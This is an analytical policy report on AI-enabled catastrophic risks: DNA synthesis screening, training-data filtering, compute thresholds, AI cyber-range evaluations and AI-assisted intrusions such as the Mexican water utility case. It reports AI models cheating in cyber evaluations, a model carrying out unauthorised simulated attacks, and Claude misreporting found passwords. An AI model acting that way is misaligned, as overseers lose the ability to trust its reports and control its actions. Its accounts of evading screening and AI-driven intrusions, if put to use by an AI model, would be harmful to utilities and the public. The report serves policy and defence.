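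The exception for unregulated organisms makes sense because related organisms share a lot of DNA, and most genes in a dangerous bacterium serve ordinary functions that keep it alive. The rule also covered the proteins that an order would encode. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so comparing DNA alone could miss that two sequences encode the same toxin.

### Why lists miss new designs

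A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes. This mattered less to screening companies when few people could design a working protein with an unfamiliar sequence, but AI design tools have made that much easier.

In a study published in Science in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether screening software would recognise proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them. Existing methods did not reliably detect the new versions, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The researchers disclosed the problem to the people who could fix it, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The updated software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to keep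 their original function.

The researchers tested the designs only on computers and didn't show that any of them would be dangerous, so their result is good evidence of a flaw in the screening software but much weaker evidence that the designs could produce a usable weapon. It also shows that companies can repair screening quickly when someone tells them what is wrong. But each repair deals with the design tools available at the time, and Wittmann and colleagues warn that further advances will require more robust screening.

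The review also describes a slower problem. As scientists study pathogens and their relatives, they add similar sequences to the reference databases, so a match with a dangerous organism becomes less distinctive and the detection method gradually becomes less effective.

Screening by function is meant to correct these faults. A company tries to establish what the molecule made from a sequence would do, instead of relying on where the sequence came from. Biologists can label known genes by their role, which lets software ignore the ordinary genes of a dangerous organism and flag a harmful gene wherever it turns up. For an unfamiliar protein, software can predict the shape and compare it with the shapes of known toxins. If done well, this would catch more threats and cause fewer false alarms.

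It is also much harder to define. A gene can contribute to disease in one organism and do nothing harmful in another, and no experimental results exist for a protein that has never been made. With a list, a company at least knows what the law expects it to catch.

The US government has moved slowly towards screening by function. The health department's voluntary *SynNA Guidance 2023* (2023) recommended that screening eventually cover all sequences recognised as contributing to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods improved. The framework that followed in 2024 set 13 October 2026 as the date for a wider definition of which sequences to screen. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised to make the standard workable.

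### The National Academies' framework of 2018

The case for looking beyond lists is older than the current AI design tools. In 2018, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a study that the Department of Defense had requested. The committee assessed capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus or making an existing bacterium more dangerous, instead of compiling another list of agents. For each capability, it considered four factors:

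- **The technology:** How easy and cheap is it to use, how fast is it developing, and what obstacles remain?
- **Its use as a weapon:** Could someone produce and deliver the result, how many people might it hurt, and how predictable would it be?
- **The actors:** What expertise, resources and size of organisation would they need?
- **Mitigation:** Could authorities prevent an attack, recognise one, trace those responsible and limit the consequences?

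The committee then ranked the capabilities by how much concern they deserved. It put re-creating known disease-causing viruses near the top and creating an entirely new pathogen much lower, because little was known about how to design one. It also identified the bottlenecks behind these judgements, so later readers could tell when a ranking needed to change.

One of those bottlenecks may already be easing. In August 2026, Science published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, Hindustan Times reports. These viruses infect bacteria and could help with new treatments, and designing one that infects people may be much harder. Still, results like this should prompt a review of a 2018 ranking, though they would give an official who only maintained a list of existing agents nothing to update.

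The framework covers skill, inputs and the defender's ability to respond, so it doesn't belong wholly to either approach. Its weakness is that it relies on expert judgement and gives no probabilities. It can help a government decide what deserves attention, but not whether a particular customer should receive a particular piece of DNA. The committee considered lists useful but insufficient on their own.

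### The US and EU rules in late 2026

The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government revised that guidance in 2023 and then made screening a funding requirement, and how an executive order in mid-2025 left the requirement's future uncertain. Under the April 2024 framework, summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the rules. The 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace that framework.

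On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, the White House issued the replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what changes:

- Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that NIST has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
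- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.
- NIST will test the software and the suppliers by playing the part of an attacker.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

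The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NIST will also maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern, so the shift from identifying those sequences by list to identifying them by function now depends largely on how NIST staff write both.

By the four tests, synthetic DNA is a poor candidate for an input control, but rules like these can make it a better one. Certification reduces the number of suppliers a funded laboratory can use. Verified software makes dangerous orders easier to recognise, and reports to the FBI make it riskier for an attacker to try one company after another.

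The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a report for China Science Daily, quotes three US biologists who raise other objections to the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse, but wants suppliers to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but worries that NIST has a great deal to do quickly without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that there are other ways to alter organisms, that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that governments should also invest in vaccines and hospital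 preparedness. Those investments would help whether a pandemic was deliberate or natural.

Congress could extend screening to the whole market. One Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). As of mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to combine the Senate bill with one from the House and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

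The EU has a proposal but no union-wide screening duty in force. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act, published in December 2025, includes new biosecurity safeguards. According to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, the main regulation was still awaiting translation in mid-2026, before formal scrutiny in Parliament and Council. Member states agreed a negotiating position in June, but it concerned a companion directive on modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*.

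American rules may affect suppliers in other countries before those countries' own laws do. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. She also warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Large suppliers' support for regulation is a reason to have their systems tested independently, though it doesn't prove that capture is happening.

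In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 over 80% of DNA providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, about 72% of all providers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker wouldn't choose a provider at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public disclosures to leave would-be attackers unsure which companies might fail. They also aim to keep DNA cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.

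### Removing hazardous material from training data

Knowledge is also an input, and developers can filter it out of a model's training data even though they can't remove it from libraries or the internet.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran one of the most thorough public experiments on filtering training data, *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and removed documents related to biological threats from some of the training sets. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text, to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated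 abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Methods that developers apply after training were far less resistant. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

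Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a smaller effect in 2025, when they filtered out text about CBRN weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 points out of 8.7). The two experiments used different models, filters and tests, so their results can't be compared directly, but they show that the effect of filtering can vary a great deal.

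More precise filters may help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens from the training data damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. In medicine, the largest filtered models performed like unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. These models were still small by commercial standards, so it isn't certain that the trend continues at larger sizes.

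Filtering has proved less durable in a model trained on genomes. The developers of Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. Black and colleagues (2025) later recovered some of the missing ability through further training. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is a reason to test each filtered model separately rather than assume that a gap that lasted in one kind of system will last in another.

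A data filter is most useful for a downloadable model that runs without a search tool. It does less for a chatbot that can search for the missing information, so safeguards on the finished system are more important there. Filters also make models less useful to legitimate users, since a model trained without data on dangerous viruses is of little help to someone developing a vaccine.

### Does computing power measure danger?

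Governments have also tried to control the advanced chips on which developers train large models. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of high-end chips to slow China's military modernisation. President Biden's 2023 executive order singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning calculations such as additions and multiplications. In January 2025, Commerce proposed a worldwide system that combined chip quotas with controls on exporting trained models, but within four months the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

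Gupta and Reddie argue that these policies share a mistaken belief, which they call the "LLM Mirage", that an AI system's danger depends primarily on how much computing power went into building it. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots.) They trace the belief to research in which language models improved predictably as developers increased their size, data and computing. Computing power became a convenient single measure of how advanced a model was, and officials then used it to judge how dangerous the model was. Concerns about weapons and cyberattacks motivated the 2023 order, but the amount of computing determined when it applied.

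They give examples of capable systems that such limits miss. Chinese companies trained two leading models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export rules. Ukraine's military uses models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest LLMs, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers.

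The Ukrainian example is more convincing, because a small model does a military job that a limit on large models would not cover. The Chinese models are weaker evidence. A chip can comply with export rules and still be powerful, so the models' success may show only that the US set its limit in the wrong place. None of these cases shows that a small specialised model could give a beginner the broad help with laboratory work that people fear from large general models.

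Gupta and Reddie also argue that because the government never defined the harm it was trying to prevent, officials could change the limits without showing that the danger had changed. When Commerce dropped its worldwide system, it cited the burden on industry and the effect on diplomacy. In December 2025, the administration authorised sales of H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. A clear definition of the harm would have made the security case for and against that decision easier to judge, though it might not have prevented it.

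Their own definition covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially facilitate such effects. An asymmetric advantage lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one. "Materially facilitate" means cutting the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. The capability must be immediate or achievable with small modifications, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets doesn't qualify.

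Gupta and Reddie describe their test as one of intent and capability, but the "or" in the first part means that either is enough. A mediocre model meets the definition if a terrorist group deliberately uses it to cause harm, and so does a model that can design a new pathogen, even if its developer opposes that use. This avoids having to prove what a developer intended, but it makes the definition very broad. A system that finds flaws in software would meet the capability test even if its owner used it only to repair them. Gupta and Reddie would exclude large models used for benign purposes when there is no credible misuse scenario, but someone can nearly always think of such a scenario for a capable general-purpose model.

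To apply the definition, they propose continuous, independent tests of what different combinations of data, algorithms and chips can do. They want the tests to check whether a system can carry out a procedure, because a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to design a workable method. The government would update its limits on chips based on the results.

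They acknowledge that central testing could favour companies with privileged access to it, that developers could train their models to do well on the tests, and that officials could define security so narrowly that they neglect harm to civilians. Their own paper concentrates on national security and doesn't try to cover civilian harms more broadly. They argue that computing power is an unstable substitute for defining and testing what makes a system dangerous, not that it is irrelevant.

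### Why governments count chips anyway

An obvious defence of chip controls is that governments can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities. Gupta and Reddie concede much of this when they explain how the policy arose. Unlike intent and eventual use, computing power is measurable, and officials can connect it to physical supply chains, licences and reporting duties. They also cite Ben Buchanan's argument that chips give the United States unusually durable leverage because production is concentrated and governments can control exports.

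A developer can also estimate the computing before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the 2023 order's limit. A regulator can therefore know before training starts that the second model deserves attention, but can't test its capabilities until some training has taken place. Even then, a failed test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

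But a fixed computing limit becomes less effective each year as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. A capability that first required 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, so a limit set at 10^26 would no longer cover every model that has it. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would then cover more and more ordinary models.

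Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, sensibly suggest using the amount of training compute to decide which models deserve closer examination, and basing decisions about safeguards on what that examination finds. The EU's AI Act works partly in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold on other grounds. Gupta and Reddie's position is fairly close to this, since they would keep compute limits as long as capability tests determined where to set them.

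Small specialised systems are still the hardest to cover with any limit of this kind. The 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to cover some of them by setting a limit 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A lower limit covers more of the relevant tools, but also more university laboratories with no experience of security rules. The letter to Australia's agriculture minister cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

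## Can AI help someone take control of water, power and other infrastructure?

Attacking a water or power company by computer requires skill more than controlled materials, and AI systems have become good at part of the work. In tests, they have taken over a simulated company network without human help. In the best-documented real case, from January 2026, an intruder used AI to move through a Mexican water utility's office computers but failed to reach the equipment that moves the water. The danger depends largely on how hard it is to get from a company's office computers to the equipment that runs its operations.

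### From the office network to the pumps

A utility usually has two sets of computers. The office network handles email, bills and staff records, while the operational technology runs the pumps, valves and turbines. An intruder in the office network can commit serious crimes, such as stealing customers' data or locking the company's files for ransom, without interrupting the water supply.

Suppose an intruder has got into a town's water company and wants to cut off the supply from its water tower. A careful company separates its two networks and leaves only a few guarded connections between them, so the intruder has to find one and get through it. The intruder then faces unfamiliar equipment, and it may not be obvious which controller runs which pump. If the intruder works that out and switches off the pump that fills the tower, the tower still holds several hours of water. An operator sees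 the level falling, and someone drives out and starts the pump by hand. If the intruder leaves the pump running instead, an overflow pipe carries the extra water away.

To do lasting harm, the intruder would have to understand how the whole system responds to each command and get past its protections. Some of these protections, such as relief valves, are mechanical, and no computer can switch them off. Engineers mostly installed them to prevent accidents, but they work against intruders too.

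Not every utility has all of these protections. The controllers in the FBI and EPA's July 2026 warning were connected directly to the internet, so the attackers could reach them without going through the office network.

An attacker who understands none of this can still cause costly disruption. Help Net Security reports that an attacker at one food plant changed the central controller's credentials and locked the operators out. In a separate case, an attacker wiped a controller's configuration. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

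If a lack of knowledge limits these attackers, AI could make a large difference, because they can use a general-purpose model to understand an industrial manual they couldn't follow on their own.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The best public evidence on AI's hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

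Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported an initial score of two completions in ten attempts, which AISI later raised to three. Meanwhile, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

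Ten attempts with each version are too few to show that the rise from three completions to six is a real improvement. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, one would still get three or fewer completions about 27% of the time, and the other six or more about 26% of the time. It matters more that models can now finish at all, since none could before April.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to utilities because it includes an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. Neither could GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But both models got stuck on the ordinary IT steps, so their failures are almost no evidence of how well they could handle industrial equipment, as AISI rightly cautioned about Mythos Preview at the time. A month later, the newer version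 of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

There was already some evidence that AI could work on industrial problems. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes how an AI agent called CAI performed in a 48-hour competition run by Dragos, an industrial security company. CAI was in first place at hours seven and eight, stayed in the top three until hour 21, and finished in the top ten. This may be because it solved the easier problems faster than the human teams, who caught up on the harder ones. The contest was a set of puzzles, though, so failed attempts did not carry the risk they would in a real attack, where someone might shut down the plant or call the police.

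AISI's shorter tests also show fast progress. They measure the length of a hacking task by how long it takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend. The longest of these tasks takes an expert only 12 hours, so the newest models are at the limit of what the tests can measure.

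AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Moonshot has since released it for download. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models achieved full exploits of software flaws in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved none.

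In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is loss of control rather than misuse, but the model could presumably carry out such attacks on request too.

### What the simulations leave out

AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, so these results don't show whether they could have broken in. The Last Ones has only about 20 machines and contains deliberate weaknesses. It has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

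Alarms could make an attack with so many steps much less likely to succeed. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. The chance of completing them all unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so a model that finishes 60% of the time when nobody is watching would finish only about 12% of the time. The attacker's chance would be higher if it were stealthier or if nobody read the alerts.

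AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. This is still worrying, because many small utilities probably have networks like that.

The tests could also underestimate the models. AISI limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who used more tokens could expect better results. But AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some high scores may not reflect the skills it meant to measure. The British government, which is trying out these models for its own defence, says in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use.

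### Attempted access, access and physical effect

News reports use "attack on infrastructure" for anything from a failed login to a blackout. The table lists separately how far the attackers got and what happened to the physical equipment.

| Case | Reported use of AI | How far the attackers got | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | None | Control systems | Widespread outages |
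| Espionage campaign reported by Anthropic, 2025 | Most of the tactical work | Networks of a few organisations | None reported |
| Caracas power supply, January 2026 | None mentioned | Control systems, reportedly | Blackout |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Much of the technical work | Office network; attempt to go further failed | None reported |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | None mentioned | Controllers exposed to the internet | Flooding and loss of pressure |

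Some of these five attacks had physical effects and others used AI, but none was reported to involve both. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and investigators may miss AI use, especially if the attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer. But the table shows that people could disrupt utilities without AI, so AI isn't necessarily responsible when they do it now.

The Ukrainian attack is the usual baseline. Ukrainian staff restored the power within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. A US government energy review, described in PropertyCasualty360's *Grid in imminent danger from cyber threats, energy report says* (2017), said the consequences of cyberattacks had been limited so far but treated the Ukrainian attack as a sign of what was possible.

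The Caracas blackout happened during the US military raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Citing press coverage, Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to manipulation of the industrial control systems that manage the city's electricity, rather than to bombs or cut power lines. If that is correct, a state with major advantages caused the blackout during a military operation, so it is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with a chatbot.

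Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* says that Iranian hackers used fairly unsophisticated methods to shut down a minor British power plant for several days in the summer of 2026. It is an opinion article, so the claim needs better confirmation.

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is stronger evidence about AI. The spies used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them, although Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The campaign shows that AI can do most of the work of an intrusion, but it is no evidence that AI can operate equipment such as a turbine, because spies who want documents don't need to go beyond the office network.

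The intrusion in Mexico comes closer to answering that question. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations, including a municipal water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help with the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 items, mostly AI-written malicious scripts.

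The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept improving it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that this reduced days or weeks of work to hours. The techniques were well known and publicly documented.

While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected the network to the industrial systems. It identified the server as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the industrial systems.

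The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment and no meaningful knowledge of it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to the water industry, points out that nobody had explicitly told the AI to look for such systems. This complicates the usual assumption that attacks on infrastructure start with someone who intends them, because an AI may now suggest the water supply as a target to an ordinary data thief.

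Dragos nevertheless plays down the danger, saying that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial systems and that it hasn't seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. This is worth taking seriously from a company that sells protection against such attacks. However, Dragos was describing attacks it had investigated by May, about when the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower.

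The wider statistics don't show how much AI contributes. Bengio and colleagues cite an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a single year, but they judge that other causes probably matter more than AI in such trends. They conclude that AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. Some of the apparent increase may also come from better detection.

### A blackout that costs $100 billion

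None of these attacks came close to a national catastrophe. Matthew van der Merwe wrote *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* in July 2026 for the *Threat Modeling* series of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. He estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

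A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days. One ten-thousandth of that is 70,000 person-days, or 280,000 people losing power for six hours. The damage is about $140 per person per day.

Other estimates of the cost are much higher. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes an older scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, in which a blackout affects 93 million people in the north-eastern United States and costs up to $1 trillion. That is up to ten times GovAI's figure for about the same number of people. A longer blackout or larger knock-on losses could explain the difference, and either would mean an attacker could cause $100 billion in damage with a smaller blackout.

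Van der Merwe considers two ways to cause such a blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, which takes time to replace. Or they could start a cascade, in which the failure of some parts of the grid overloads others, and then prevent operators from restoring power. He finds no single, narrow technical obstacle in either case that AI might remove. The main constraint seems to be the organisational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

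An example with invented numbers shows why this is so hard. Suppose a group has to disable 50 sites at once, and each attack has a 90% chance of working. If it attacks exactly 50 sites, its chance of disabling them all is only 0.5%. If it attacks 60, its chance of disabling at least 50 rises to about 97%. But if defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each intrusion in advance, they have about a 70% chance of noticing at least one of the 60, and they can then warn everybody else.

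An AI system that only improved the odds at each site would therefore help less than one that let a few people quietly manage 60 intrusions at once. Help with managing many intrusions could become a concern. In Mexico, the attacker used AI to steal data from several systems at the same time, though stealing data from a few networks falls far short of coordinating an attack on a national grid.

In *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, an older memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake also concluded that disrupting the grid would be extremely difficult but not impossible, and would take months of planning, significant resources and a team. The Mexican case is a reason to lower his estimate of the time, and perhaps of the team's size, since AI did in hours what used to take days or weeks.

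### Why the larger scenario is a poor trigger

A developer might decide to apply expensive safeguards once its model could enable a $100 billion attack on the grid. GovAI argues against using the scenario this way, and its reasons depend on who the attacker is.

For less skilled attackers, the threshold would probably come too late. An AI system that could enable them to carry out such a complicated operation would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, which should already have led the developer to act.

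The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or a wider war seems to stop them. If so, a better AI system would make an attack easier for governments that had already decided against it, and its effect on the risk is unclear.

Some evidence suggests that fear of retaliation deters states from attacking infrastructure. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that hackers linked to the Chinese government have entered US infrastructure systems, but Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, says that states know the risks of attacking the United States directly. Experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Fear of retaliation does much less to prevent accidents, and it weakens once a war has begun. If the reports about Caracas are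 correct, the United States attacked the power supply there when it was already using force.

Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder in Mexico, and a group that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. If AI gave such groups abilities that only states have now, deterrence would protect utilities much less than it does today.

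GovAI finds attacks costing $10 billion qualitatively easier and thinks they may provide more useful thresholds. This seems right, because a threshold should identify a dangerous model before the model makes the worst outcome possible. But at the same cost per person per day, $10 billion still means 10 million people without power for a week, or about 1,000 times the largest recorded disruption. A model could help someone flood a pumping station or close a town's treatment plant while falling far short of this level. Developers can't reasonably withhold a model over every such possibility, so smaller attacks are mostly a problem for the utilities and whoever helps defend them.

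### What would a weapons-focused assessor look for?

An assessor who tracked dangerous materials, or who tested AI models only for help with CBRN weapons, would have missed the danger in Mexico, because the attacker used two commercial AI services, published techniques and a manufacturer's documentation.

Adding "cyber weapons" to the list of harms would be sensible, but customs officers would have nothing to inspect. Claude wrote the program only when the attacker needed it, and similar tools help security staff test their own networks. Someone has to test a model's capabilities to find out whether it can produce such a program.

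The AI model itself is the one input that a weapons-focused assessor might still try to restrict. It meets only some of the four tests for an input control. It isn't strictly necessary, since attackers caused a blackout in Ukraine without one. The strongest models are scarce and have few suppliers, so developers can limit them to vetted organisations and close the accounts of known attackers. But harmful use is hard to recognise, because a defender looking for flaws to repair sends much the same requests as an attacker looking for a way in.

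The scarcity is also temporary. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind, restricting a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by about that long. The gap may change, because AISI measured it before any downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or take it back, and users can remove its safeguards.

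Price won't stop many attackers either, because they can afford to fail many times. A full attempt on one of AISI's ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With downloadable models, it costs an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

A few months' delay is still valuable if defenders use it. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions can also slow defensive work, so the delay's benefit depends on giving defenders early access to models that attackers can't yet use.

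### What can a utility do?

In Mexico, an ordinary password stopped the attack. That is encouraging, since a small utility can afford a good password, but a single lucky guess might have let the intruder into the next network.

Inexpensive precautions can offset a large increase in attempted attacks. A utility can make it harder for intruders to move from its office network to its control systems by closing unnecessary connections between the two, securing remote access and replacing default passwords. If these steps cut an intruder's chance of reaching the control systems from 20% to 2%, the utility could face ten times as many office network intrusions and expect no more of them to reach those systems. AISI recommends similar basic precautions for any organisation, including prompt software updates and good records of network activity.

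Dragos expects prevention to become less effective as models improve, and urges utilities to monitor their industrial networks to catch intruders who get through. Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a financial interest in the advice. But what happened in Mexico supports the advice. AI identified the industrial connection there within hours, and staff have less time to notice an intruder who moves quickly from the office network to the control systems.

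AI can help utilities find their own weaknesses before attackers do, but utilities have to use it more carefully than attackers. Bengio and colleagues point out that there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI security tools, which makes the tools hard to adopt where reliability is essential. A utility can't use a tool that fails nine times out of ten on the controls that keep a hospital supplied with water, even though an attacker could accept that failure rate.

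Small utilities also need money and expertise. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the federal government and AI companies to repair flaws together before attackers use them. S&P Global reports that the order also directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. The American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, has started a programme to assess its members' office and industrial security, with funding from the Department of Energy.

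Some intruders will get through anyway, and a utility then has to keep the service running while it removes them. Locked Shields is an international exercise held in Tallinn. Its main purpose is to teach participants how to operate infrastructure through a successful attack, according to Conway, an expert quoted by the security training organisation SANS. But almost all participants are military staff, few of whom work with industrial controls in their normal jobs, so the training mostly doesn't reach the engineers who would have to start the pumps by hand.

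## Can AI give someone control over what people see and believe?

AI systems can now change people's minds in a text conversation more effectively than expert humans can. But controlling what a whole population believes also requires reaching that population, and most people who have used AI for propaganda so far have reached few readers. Those who already own a channel that many people rely on are in a much stronger position, and AI assistants are becoming such a channel.

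### Three meanings of "control of media"

Suppose a mining company wants a town to vote for a new quarry. It could have a chatbot argue the case with residents one at a time, have an AI system write 5,000 letters to the local newspaper under invented names, or buy the newspaper. These involve different capabilities, though people might call any of them "control of media".

Whether an AI can persuade a resident in conversation depends on the model, its training and its instructions, so researchers can test for this in advance. Writing many letters also depends on the model, but nearly every model can do it, and the company still needs an editor who will print them. Control of the newspaper comes from ownership, so the owner could keep the quarry's critics out of print without AI, and a rival with a better model still wouldn't have a newspaper.

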